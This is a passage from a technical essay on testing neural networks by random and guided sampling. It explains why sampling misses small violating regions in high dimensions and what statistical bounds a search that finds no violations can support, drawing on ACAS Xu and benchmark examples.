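A tool that used this method would be "probably sound" in the sense of Boetius and colleagues, while SobolBox would need a Lipschitz constant and padding to qualify. The method also assumes that the most extreme outputs come from the edge of the input set, which need not be true of a neural network. The absolute-value network has its lowest output at 0, in the middle of its box, and a spike can be anywhere. Without that assumption, the balls have to cover the whole box, and the number of balls grows with dimension much as the number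 of grid points does. Lew and colleagues state that some smoothness assumption is necessary, because otherwise one can construct problems that need arbitrarily many samples.

Guarantees of this kind can be weak when there are few samples. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) calculates one for a program that predicts the motion of a simulated cart. The program had passed a test that allowed errors of up to 0.01. With L = 1.27 and 40 simulated runs, the guarantee is only that the error is at most 2.97, at 95 per cent confidence. It doesn't apply at a wall in the cart's path, where the motion changes too abruptly to have a Lipschitz constant.

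### Testing every input

If the allowed set is finite, a tester can run every input, so no spike goes untested. Every input box on a computer is technically finite, since a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. Manino and colleagues checked 58 properties of standard mathematical functions and 57 properties of activation functions against every possible 32-bit input, and found that 29 of the 115 fail.

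One of the failures involves SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286. A random search could easily miss such a small dip.

Exhaustive testing is rarely feasible for more than one input. Two unrestricted 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and testing a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the same calculation for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. At some tens of microseconds each, the 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken over 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible as long as the mechanism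 is treated as a black box. He proposed using the mechanism's internal structure instead. Formal verifiers do this by using the network's weights, so their analysis includes the 15 extra units of a spike.

Engineers can also shrink the set of allowed inputs. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) add a layer that rounds each input to a coarse grid before it reaches the ACAS Xu networks. Each network then receives only finitely many different inputs, so running it on all of them verifies it. This works because the ACAS Xu networks have few input variables, and the proof covers the system with the rounding layer, not the original network.

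*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applies rounding to whole encounters, in which the networks give advice repeatedly as the aircraft move. The method works backwards from near-collisions and checks whether the networks' advice could have led there. It proves the rounded system safe when the aircraft receiving the advice flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes.

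### Networks that nobody designed to fail

No engineer would add a spike to a collision-avoidance network, and training isn't intended to produce one. For many networks, it may well be true that training rarely produces violating sets small enough for the search to miss. But this is a claim about likelihood that the samples don't establish, so a user who relies on it needs evidence about trained networks of a similar kind. Training alone doesn't rule out hidden counterexamples, because researchers can also train networks to hide them deliberately.

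Berner and colleagues' theorem is about the worst network in a class, and they leave open whether typical networks behave as badly. But their experiments show that narrow errors can arise without anyone designing them. They trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy one-dimensional function. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as high. They also trained networks to imitate networks with random weights. In the hardest one-dimensional case with 100 samples, the largest error was about 11 times the average, because the random network had spikes that fell between the samples. Both experiments measured how well a network matches a target, not whether it violates a safety property.

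The study of whole ACAS Xu encounters provides evidence about safety itself. Its search through rounded states usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks, without rounding, allowed a near-collision. For comparison, the researchers ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the same number as in an earlier assessment of the collision risk. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 unsafe encounters on average. When they started at different altitudes and converged, 100 batches contained only seven in total. At least 93 of those batches therefore contained no failures, even though the system was unsafe.

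An encounter involves many decisions in a row, so these figures do not give the violation rate of any single query, but they do show that a large random search can miss every failure in a network, even one that nobody designed to hide them. The failures the random search did find were also unrepresentative. In the seven unsafe encounters with converging altitudes, the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 343 feet per second, while the systematic search found a near-collision at 964.

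## How much of an input box random samples cover

A finite number of points has no volume, so even a trillion samples cover none of the box in the literal sense. A random search offers only a chance of landing in the violating set. That chance depends on the number of samples, N, and on the violation rate, p, which for uniform sampling is the violating set's share of the box's volume. All N samples miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one of them hits with probability

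1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is almost equal to exp(−pN). For a 95 per cent chance of a hit, this has to fall to 0.05, which happens when pN is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The search therefore needs about

N = 3/p

samples: 3,000 if the violating set fills a thousandth of the box, and three million if it fills a millionth. Extra confidence is cheap, because a 99.9 per cent chance takes only 2.3 times as many samples as a 95 per cent chance. Small violating sets are expensive, because a set with a thousandth of the volume takes a thousand times as many. The same formula, read backwards, limits how large p can plausibly be after a search that found nothing.

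### How the violating set shrinks with dimension

If the violating set is a box that spans a share s of each side of the input box, then with d inputs its share of the volume is p = sᵈ. The table shows the results for a violating box that spans 10 per cent of each side. The last column instead gives the share of each side that the violating box would have to span for a million samples to hit it with 95 per cent probability.

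| Inputs | Example | p at 10% of each side | Samples for a 95% chance | Share of each side that a million samples can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A simple controller | 10⁻² | 300 | 0.17% |
| 5 | ACAS Xu | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 8% |
| 30 | A sentence classifier | 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 65% |
| 784 | An MNIST picture | 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ | 3 × 10⁷⁸⁴ | 98.4% |
| 3,072 | A CIFAR-10 picture | 10⁻³⁰⁷² | 3 × 10³⁰⁷² | 99.6% |

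A laptop can run the 300,000 samples for five inputs in seconds, but with 30 inputs, a computer testing a billion samples per second would need almost 100 trillion years. Even if the violating set is wider and spans half of each side for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, p is only about 10⁻²³⁶.

Real violating sets may not have this shape. If a violation depends on only three of the 784 pixels, the set spans the full range of the other 781, and p is s³. Near a given picture, the inputs a classifier mislabels often lie beyond a nearly flat boundary, so the violating set looks more like a corner cut off the box than a smaller box inside it. Random samples also rarely land in such a corner, but for a different reason.

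### Why random samples stay far from the worst case

Take a network that adds up its inputs, so that the output is x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d, and let each input range from −1 to 1. The highest output is d, at the corner where every input is 1. A uniform sample has an average output of 0. Each input has a variance of 1/3, and the variances of independent inputs add up, so the standard deviation of the output is √(d/3). The maximum therefore lies

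d / √(d/3) = √(3d)

standard deviations above the average.

Suppose the property requires the output to stay below half its maximum, or d/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent variables, limits the chance that a sum of this kind reaches t to at most exp(−t²/(2d)). With t = d/2, the chance that a random sample violates the property is at most exp(−d/8).

| Inputs | Distance to the maximum, in standard deviations | Upper limit on the chance of reaching half the maximum | Level that one sample in a million exceeds, as a share of the maximum |
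|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 30 | 9.5 | 0.02 | 48% |
| 784 | 48 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 10% |
| 3,072 | 96 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 5% |

The limit is loose for five inputs, where the true chance is about 2.5 per cent, but for pictures even the limit is far too small for any search to succeed. High and low values largely cancel in a random sample of 784 inputs, so their average practically never reaches 0.5. Increasing the number of samples from a million to a trillion raises the best output only from about 10 per cent of the maximum to about 14 per cent.

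For local robustness, this means that random samples may start to find counterexamples only when ε is much larger than the smallest value at which they exist. Suppose a classifier changes its label when the sum of the pixel changes reaches some threshold. At the smallest ε that allows this, every pixel has to shift by the full ε in the right direction. If ε is twice as large, the changes need to add up to only half their maximum, but for a 784-pixel image, a random sample reaches that with a probability of less than 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A search with a million samples is likely to succeed only when ε is about ten times as large as necessary.

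The gap is widest for the plain sum, where every input matters equally, but it also appears in trained networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √d times as large as the smallest harmful change. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extend this to noise drawn uniformly from a box, and to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the picture. They define tolerance to noise as the size at which 1.5 per cent of random samples change the label. They fitted one constant to a linear classifier for MNIST and used it to predict the tolerance of VGG-19, a deep network for photographs. The prediction agreed well with measurements on 200 images. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, their formula puts the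 tolerance to noise at about 160 times the smallest harmful change. The true gap may be wider, because the smallest harmful change for VGG-19 was found by a search algorithm, which may have missed a smaller one.

### What one gradient step can do

For a linear function, a gradient search finds in one step the corner that random samples cannot approach. The gradient lists the weight of each input. The search sets each input with a positive weight to its upper limit and each input with a negative weight to its lower limit, which gives the highest output in the box. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whether there are five inputs or 3,072. A tool without access to the network's internals can still measure the weights by running the network once at a starting point and once more for each input, with that input slightly changed. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that takes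 3,073 runs.

The search keeps part of this advantage even if it can move in only some directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers a search for the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. For linear classifiers, the smallest harmful change in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one overall. If m is 1 per cent of d, the factor is 10, whatever the value of d.

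A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the whole box lies within one piece, a single step finds the worst corner. Otherwise the slope changes within the box, so PGD takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slope after each.

PGD can get stuck in flat regions. Suppose the network outputs ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − 0.9d), again with inputs from −1 to 1. The output and its slope are both zero until the sum exceeds 90 per cent of its maximum, so PGD stays where it started if it starts below that threshold. With one input this is rarely a problem, because 5 per cent of random starting points already lie beyond the flat region. With 784 inputs, random samples will almost certainly all fall inside the flat region, and PGD will not move them out.

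The second is local optima. Let each input range from −2 to 3, and let the output be the average of the inputs' absolute values. The highest output is 3, when every input is 3. But PGD pushes an input that starts below zero towards −2, where its absolute value is 2. From a uniform starting point, about 60 per cent of the inputs start above zero and move towards 3, so a run on a high-dimensional box ends near 2.6. This is much better than a random sample, which averages 1.3, but it doesn't refute the false property "output below 2.9". A run can refute it only if at least 90 per cent of the inputs start above zero. With five inputs, all five must do so. This happens in 8 per cent of runs, so 37 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. With 784 inputs, the probability of success is below 10⁻⁶¹ per run, by Hoeffding's inequality.

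Restarting PGD from random points is therefore also a form of random sampling. The formula is the same, except that p is now the share of the box from which a run ends at a counterexample. That share can be far larger than the violating set, which is why restarts work so well on many networks. The designers of a VNN-COMP benchmark for vision transformers used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to remove images with easily found counterexamples. A search of that size has a 95 per cent chance of success if runs from 0.3 per cent of the box lead to a counterexample. The starting points need not all be random. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a tool that runs 128 searches in parallel, some from the ends of the input ranges and the rest from uniform samples.

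On small networks, the difference between random sampling and gradient search can be modest. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) compares both with the theorem prover Z3 on ten small networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Z3 found the most severe violation on seven of the ten. Its violations were 1.1 to 1.6 times as severe as those from gradient search and 1.2 to 2.5 times as severe as those from random sampling. On the two-layer networks, gradient search was competitive with Z3.

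### Spreading the points evenly

Random points form clusters and leave gaps, so spreading them out seems to make better use of them. Latin hypercube sampling, the method in BoxRL-NNV, spreads the points along each input separately. To place 100 points, it cuts each input's range into 100 equal slices and puts exactly one point in every slice. It then combines the slices of different inputs at random.

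Latin hypercube sampling works well if the violation depends on one input. When the violating set covers 2 per cent of that input's range and the full range of the others, it contains at least one whole slice, so 100 Latin hypercube points are certain to hit it. The same number of independent points would have an 87 per cent chance. But the method guarantees little about covering combinations of inputs. Cutting all five ACAS Xu inputs into 100 slices gives ten billion cells, and 100 points occupy 100 of them. BoxRL-NNV uses a variant that spreads the points more evenly across several dimensions, but the number of cells stays the same.

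Das writes that Latin hypercube sampling needs fewer samples than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The saving can be large when estimating an average, but it is slight when searching for a small set that fills a fraction p of the box. Each Latin hypercube point is individually uniform over the box, so N points produce pN hits on average, just as independent points do. The chance of at least one hit can't exceed the average number of hits, so a 95 per cent chance takes at least 0.95/p samples, compared with 3/p for independent ones. Even perfectly spread points therefore reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of only about three, while adding one input variable can increase it by a factor of ten.

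SobolBox uses Sobol points, which cover combinations of inputs more evenly. With two inputs and 16 points, there are five ways to cut the square into 16 equal rectangles by repeatedly halving its sides: 16 by 1, 8 by 2, 4 by 4, 2 by 8 and 1 by 16. A good set of points has exactly one point in every rectangle for all five cuts. *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* (Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf, 2015) gives the general definition, in which each box of volume 2ᵗ/N produced by halving contains exactly 2ᵗ of the N points. A small t means an even spread. The paper cites constructions in which t is at most 5d, where d is the number of inputs. For 784 inputs, that bound may not guarantee anything until there are 2³⁹²⁰ points. Halving each of the 784 sides once gives about 10²³⁶ cells, and a million points leave nearly all of them empty.

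Every arrangement of points leaves gaps. If one cuts the box into N + 1 equal slabs, N points must leave at least one slab empty, so there is always an empty box with a volume of at least 1/(N + 1). Aistleitner and colleagues prove that the largest gap also grows with dimension. An example with nine points and 784 inputs illustrates their argument. Each input has a pattern that records which of the nine points lie in the lower half of its range and which in the upper half. If all nine lie in the same half for some input, the other half of the box is empty. Otherwise only 510 patterns are possible, so two of the 784 inputs must have the same pattern. Every point is then low on both inputs or high on both, so the quarter of the box that is low on the first and high on the second is empty.

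The guaranteed empty volume grows slowly with dimension, however. For a million points and 784 inputs, the theorem guarantees an empty box of about 2.4 millionths of the volume, compared with one millionth from the slabs. *An upper bound on the minimal dispersion* (2017) proves that a suitable set of points can hit every box of a given volume, and that the number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. *New bounds on the minimal dispersion* (2021) improves on some of the earlier bounds using randomly chosen points, so the points don't need to be carefully placed. Higher dimension makes violating boxes harder to hit almost entirely because it shrinks their volume. A box that kept 1 per cent of the volume would be easy to hit even with 784 inputs, but one that spans 10 per cent of each side has a volume of 10⁻⁷⁸⁴.

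### Sampling when the allowed set is not a box

Some queries link their inputs, for example by requiring one aircraft to be at least as fast as another. If all the conditions are linear, the allowed set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A sampler could draw points from a box around the polytope and discard those outside the polytope, but in high dimensions it may discard nearly all of them. For example, if each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1 and their sum may not exceed 1, the allowed set fills 1/d! of the box, which is one part in 120 for five inputs and about one part in 3 × 10³² for 30.

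A random walk avoids this waste. Starting from an allowed point, it picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line in that direction leaves the polytope, and jumps to a random point between them. After enough jumps, the points are close to uniformly distributed.

In *PEREGRINN*, Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) start a complete verifier with polytope sampling. Their tool uses the Volesti library to draw uniform points from the allowed set and runs the network on each. It stops if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it goes on to a search that covers every allowed input, so failed sampling never counts as evidence of safety. They tested the tool on MNIST pictures, where uniform samples should find only the most blatant violations. When they tested how much individual components contributed, they always kept the sampling step, so their results do not show how often it helped.

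### Shrinking the search region

A sampler can also use samples that found no violation to narrow its search region. If a round of samples halves the region's volume without excluding any of the violating set, p doubles. Ten such rounds raise p about a thousandfold.

Das, Mohalik and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, built a falsifier called FFN on this idea. (This is Moumita Das, not the developer of BoxRL-NNV.) FFN first turns the property into a target for one output. Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, so FFN tries to maximise that score. For property 3, under which the same score must never be the lowest, it tries to minimise it. The search then repeats these steps:

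1. Draw 30 uniform samples per input from the current region, which makes 150 for ACAS Xu, and stop if one is a counterexample.
2. Divide the samples into a few good ones, with the best values of the target output, and the remaining bad ones.
3. Pick one good sample and one input variable at random.
4. For each bad sample, move a limit of that variable to a random value between the bad sample and the good one, so that the bad sample falls outside the region.

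If every range shrinks to less than a millionth without a counterexample, FFN starts again with new random numbers. It stops after 60 seconds.

Das, Mohalik and colleagues ran FFN 100 times per query and listed 43 ACAS Xu queries on which it found a counterexample in more than 90 runs. The hardest of these, property 2 on one network of the first group, took 69,740 samples and 19 seconds. On another property 2 query, FFN needed half a second, while the formal verifiers Neurify and nnenum needed 6 seconds and 50 seconds respectively. On property 8, nnenum took 0.1 seconds and FFN took 5.

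The sample counts also show that many of these queries are easy. FFN needed fewer than 150 samples, less than one full round, on 25 of the 43 queries, including six where a single sample was enough. FFN samples uniformly in its first round, so the shrinking can have contributed little to those results.

BoxRL-NNV's "holds" verdicts for property 2 in the fourth and fifth groups are wrong, because FFN found counterexamples on both networks in all 100 runs, using 986 and 170 samples respectively. If the violation rates are roughly one in 986 and one in 170, 100 independent samples would find a counterexample only about 10 per cent of the time on the first network and 45 per cent on the second.

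Shrinking the box can also remove the violating set. Take the absolute-value network again, with inputs from −2 to 3, the false property "output below 2.5", and samples at −1.9, 0.5 and 1.5. The best sample is −1.9, so FFN would lower the upper limit to exclude the other two. This also excludes all the counterexamples, which lie between 2.5 and 3, so the search can find one only by starting again.

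FFN's results come from networks with five inputs, and Das, Mohalik and colleagues left image classifiers to future work. The method would scale poorly to images. An MNIST image would require 23,520 samples per round, and each round narrows only one input, so narrowing all 784 inputs once would take at least 18 million samples.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) uses a related method, multi-level splitting, to estimate very small violation rates. The method draws samples, keeps those closest to breaking the property, generates new samples from them that are at least as close, and repeats. If each level keeps a tenth of the samples, estimating a violation rate of 10⁻¹² takes about 12 levels instead of trillions of independent draws. Unlike FFN, the method does not need the promising inputs to lie in one small box. But it relies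 on the output to show which samples are closer to a violation, so it can also fail on a flat region or a narrow spike.

### How many inputs really vary

The number of inputs says little about the size of a network. Ladner and colleagues list both for the benchmarks in the 2026 competition:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | Synthetic test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
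| cGAN | Generating pictures of a road | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| CORA | Classifying small pictures | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The largest cGAN network has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but both have five inputs. Finding a violating box that spans 10 per cent of each side of the input box therefore takes 300,000 samples for either network, though each sample takes longer to run on the larger one. The safeNLP networks are smaller than both, but finding such a box takes 3 × 10³⁰ samples.

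A query can also fix some of the inputs. VGGNet16 takes photographs with 150,528 values, but in some of its queries only one pixel can change, so at most three values are free. A uniform search can cover the range of those values thoroughly, even though the network is among the largest in the competition. In a benchmark on distorted MNIST digits, the network has 792 inputs, but each query fixes the 784 pixels of the original picture, so only the eight numbers that describe the distortion can vary.

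The way an engineer writes a query can increase the number of free inputs. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when a camera shifts or turns slightly. One number describes the movement, but the query gives separate lower and upper limits for each of 5,376 pixel values. The box therefore contains vast numbers of pictures that no camera movement would produce. A tester who sampled movements could search that one dimension very well, but would learn nothing about the other pictures in the box, which the query also covers.

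Finally, a network's output may not depend on some of the inputs that are free to vary. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that uses only its first input. The problem is then one-dimensional whatever d is, and the gap between random noise and the worst case disappears. A violating set that depends on only m inputs has the same share of the volume whether the box has m dimensions or thousands, so random sampling benefits even when we don't know which inputs matter.

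Even with few inputs, a random search is thorough only down to a certain scale. With two inputs, a million samples will probably find a violating square that spans 0.17 per cent of each side of the box. If the square spans 0.01 per cent, p is 10⁻⁸, and the search needs 300 million samples for about the same chance of finding it. A large network has more units that can form such narrow features, and having few inputs does not limit how narrow they can be.

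## What zero violations in N samples does support

A search that finds no counterexample can't show that the property holds. If the samples are random, though, it does limit the violation rate p, the probability that one draw is a counterexample. N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A clean run becomes less likely as p rises, and its probability drops to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

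If the violation rate p were above 1 − 0.05^(1/N), a tester would see N clean samples less than 5 per cent of the time. After a clean run, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below this limit. The limit is slightly less than 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is just under 3. A million clean samples support the claim that the violation rate is below 3 in a million.

| Clean samples | Limit on p, 95% confidence | 3/N | Limit on p, 99.9% confidence |
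|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 49.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 6.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 0.069% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 in a million | 3 in a million | 6.9 in a million |

BoxRL-NNV draws 100 points on an ACAS Xu query. Even if those points were independent, finding no violations among them would not rule out a violation rate of almost 3 per cent.

A single counterexample shows that the property is false, but the tester may still want to know how common violations are. If one violation is found in a fixed number of samples, N, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 4.7/N.

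### What the 95 per cent refers to

The 95 per cent describes the testing procedure, which leads to a false claim in at most 5 per cent of tests, whatever the true violation rate. This does not mean that 95 per cent of the claims are true. Suppose a company tests many networks with a million samples each, and claims a violation rate below 3 in a million whenever it finds no violations. If every network's true rate is 4 in a million, about 1.8 per cent of the tests will find no violations. The company therefore makes a claim in only about 1.8 per cent of its tests, and all of those claims are false.

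To give a probability that p itself is below some limit, the tester needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After N clean samples, Bayes' rule then gives

probability that p is below x = 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ⁺¹,

and the 95 per cent limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(N+1)). This is the earlier formula with one extra sample, so for a million samples the two limits differ by only one part in a million. The probability that the next draw is a counterexample is 1/(N + 2).

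The confidence and Bayesian calculations give matching numbers but support different claims. The confidence calculation treats p as fixed and the samples as random, while the Bayesian one treats p as uncertain given the observed samples, so its result is reliable only if the prior is reasonable. A uniform prior would be badly wrong for the company above.

The uniform prior also assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, so it gives the property no chance of holding. A tester could instead give the property an even chance of holding and spread the other half of the probability uniformly over p. A million clean samples would then raise the probability that the property holds to 99.9999 per cent. Nearly all of that increase comes from the prior, which assigns very little probability to nonzero rates below a millionth. If the tester instead spreads the second half evenly over the orders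 of magnitude from 10⁻¹² to 1, the same samples raise the probability only from 50 to about 68 per cent.

### When the bound applies

The formula multiplies the probabilities of N separate misses, so the samples must be drawn independently. Plain Sobol points are deterministic, so the formula does not apply to them. A network could violate the property everywhere except in tiny regions around the Sobol points, and the search would still find no violations. SobolBox stores its points for reuse, which saves time, but a second run on the same network and points adds no evidence.

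Randomising the points only partly solves this. A tester can shift the whole set by one random amount, wrapping any point that leaves the box to the opposite side. Each point is then uniformly distributed, but the points still depend on one another, so the set is only guaranteed to provide as much evidence as one independent draw. A thousand separately shifted sets with no violations support a violation rate below 0.3 per cent, however many points each set contains.

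Searches that use earlier results to choose later points have a similar problem. FFN, the falsifier that shrinks its search region, draws only its first round from the whole box, so only that round's samples count toward N. For PGD with random restarts, the bound applies to the share of starting points from which a run reaches a counterexample. If the tool also checks the starting points, the violation rate can't exceed that share.

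The tester must also fix a stopping rule that counts every sample. The tester can still stop early or continue past the planned N while the run is clean. If the true violation rate is p, the claim that p is below 3/N becomes false only once N reaches 3/p, and a run stays clean that long at most 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee fails if the tester starts again after a violation and reports only the clean run. With a violation rate of 3 in a million, one run of a million samples has a 5 per cent chance of being clean, but 20 such runs have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one clean run.

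Retraining after a violation is legitimate, but it produces a new network, which has to be tested on new samples. If an engineer keeps adjusting a network until it passes the same million inputs, the network depends on those samples, and the bound no longer applies.

Testing more queries creates more chances for a false claim. If a tester runs all 186 ACAS Xu instances and finds no violations, an average of up to about nine of the resulting claims could be false. To keep the chance of even one false claim below 5 per cent, the tester can allow each query an error probability of 0.05/186. This raises each limit from 3/N to 8.2/N. The limit grows slowly with the number of queries, reaching only about 17/N for a million.

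Finally, the samples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. Uniform sampling from the box of property 3 treats every permitted combination of distance, angle and speed as equally likely, but in real traffic some are more likely than others. If some inputs are up to K times as likely in use as in the test, the violation rate in use can be up to K times as high. For example, if the real inputs to a five-input network are spread evenly over a smaller box that spans 10 per cent of each side, only about ten of a million uniform samples land there. The upper limit on the violation rate then rises from 3 in a million to 30 per cent.

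Engineers often know the real input distribution only roughly. A probability box represents this uncertainty with upper and lower limits on each cumulative probability. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, run samples from such boxes through ReLU networks, including those of ACAS Xu. They prove error bounds for the result that hold if the samples cover the probability box densely enough.

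### Random noise, attackers and acceptable risk

If sensor noise is uniform within the box, the violation rate is the chance that noise causes a failure. Whether 3 in a million is low enough depends on how often the system runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 2.6 million a day, so this rate would allow almost eight failures a day.

An attacker searches for violations rather than drawing inputs at random. In the previous section's example of a network that adds up 784 inputs, a random sample reaches half the maximum output with a probability below 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but a single gradient step finds an input that does. A million random samples without a violation would support a correct claim about that network's violation rate, but they wouldn't protect it against this attack.

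The violation rate and the distance to the nearest counterexample can rank two networks in opposite orders. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) compares two classifiers around the same input. The first misclassifies most of the surrounding inputs and the second misclassifies fewer, but the second has the closer counterexample. An attacker who can make only tiny changes may succeed only against the second classifier, but random noise causes more errors in the first.

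Baluta and colleagues also measured the largest input change at which the violation rate stays below a low threshold, and found that it correlated strongly with the size of the changes that prominent attacks need. They caution that the two quantities are different. The correlation is useful for comparing networks, but it can't certify that any one of them will withstand an attack.

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the risk of a violation is below that level. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training one that never makes a mistake is almost certainly infeasible, and a network large enough to be useful is probably too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to deploy. In 2019, Mangal, Nori and Orso similarly proposed a definition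 of robustness that has to hold only with high probability.

A rate can also be more informative than a verdict of "violated". Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, point out that a formal verifier gives this same verdict whether a region contains one isolated counterexample or a large unsafe area. Webb and colleagues tracked the violation rate while they trained an MNIST classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in pixel values that range from 0 to 1. Robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

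Some requirements are about proportions, so no single input can violate them. For example, Boetius and colleagues verify a fairness rule that requires a network to approve members of a disadvantaged group at least, say, 80 per cent as often as members of an advantaged one.

When there is an attacker, a safety case must account for the worst case. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method may miss counterexamples that occupy too small a region or have zero volume. With a worst-case proof, an engineer also doesn't need to know the distribution of inputs. Very low violation rates are also hard to establish by plain sampling, since a limit of one in a billion takes three billion samples without a violation.

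The choice therefore depends mainly on where the inputs come from. Engineers can measure the distribution of sensor noise and sample from it, but they can't do this for an attacker, who will look for violations the samples missed.

### Estimating the violation rate

Plain sampling can't measure violation rates far below 1/N. The multilevel splitting method of Webb and colleagues can estimate much smaller rates. It approaches a violation through a series of levels, estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiplies these chances together. To generate new samples at each level, it copies the samples that reached it and moves the copies through many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take a copy back below that level. When the property holds, no sample ever reaches a violation and the method could run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running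 estimate falls below a threshold and return a rate of zero.

One experiment compared splitting with plain sampling on 500 properties of a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of these, 172 are violated and 328 hold. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no counterexample for eight of the violated ones. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

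A returned zero is still not a bound like 3/N. In their MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues set the threshold at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which no feasible number of independent samples could support. The stopping rule guarantees only that the method's own estimate would have fallen below the threshold. The true rate may be much higher if the random steps never reach an isolated violating region, such as a spike.

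Baluta and colleagues' tool PROVERO checks whether the violation rate is below a threshold θ. The tester also chooses a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is between these bounds, either answer is acceptable. Baluta and colleagues call this guarantee "soundness", but counterexamples may still exist after a "yes", so a "yes" doesn't show that the property holds. The guarantee requires independent samples and assumes nothing about the network's architecture.

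One could estimate the rate and compare it with the threshold. For θ = 10 per cent, η = 0.1 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, Baluta and colleagues' formula for this approach gives 55 million samples, which would take more than 1,000 GPU hours on a large image classifier. PROVERO instead runs a series of statistical tests and varies their settings as it goes, which greatly reduces the number of samples needed on real networks.

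A clean run requires far fewer samples than such estimates. Only 4,603 samples without a violation are enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent. Halving that limit doubles the number of samples required, whereas halving the tolerance in the estimate quadruples it.

The toolbox in *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) shows the same difference. It tests whether a network's output stays inside a given set with a chosen probability. If it doesn't, the toolbox calculates how much larger the set has to be, and if there is room to spare, it can shrink the set. In one example, a small network's four inputs follow a distribution with frequent extreme values. The two outputs must stay within 20,000 of the origin with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the tester wants 99.9 per cent confidence in the result.

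SAVER offers two methods. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error across an entire estimated distribution, and needs 3,800,452 samples. The other, scenario optimisation, finds the smallest set of the required shape that contains every sampled output, and needs 12,510. The larger sample allows a much tighter radius, about 767 instead of 16,221. But the first method's estimate can be off by 0.1 percentage points, so strictly the smaller radius guarantees only 99.8 per cent.

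The argument behind 3/N gives an even smaller sample size here. The probability that more than a share x of the distribution lies above the largest of N independent values is at most (1 − x)ᴺ, so 6,905 samples are enough at the confidence SAVER uses in this example. The formula behind the 12,510 also covers problems where the tester adjusts several quantities at once.

A tester can also use this result to interpret the range of sampled outputs. After a million independent draws, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 new inputs in a million will produce an output above the highest one found. The tester can't say how far above it those outputs will be.

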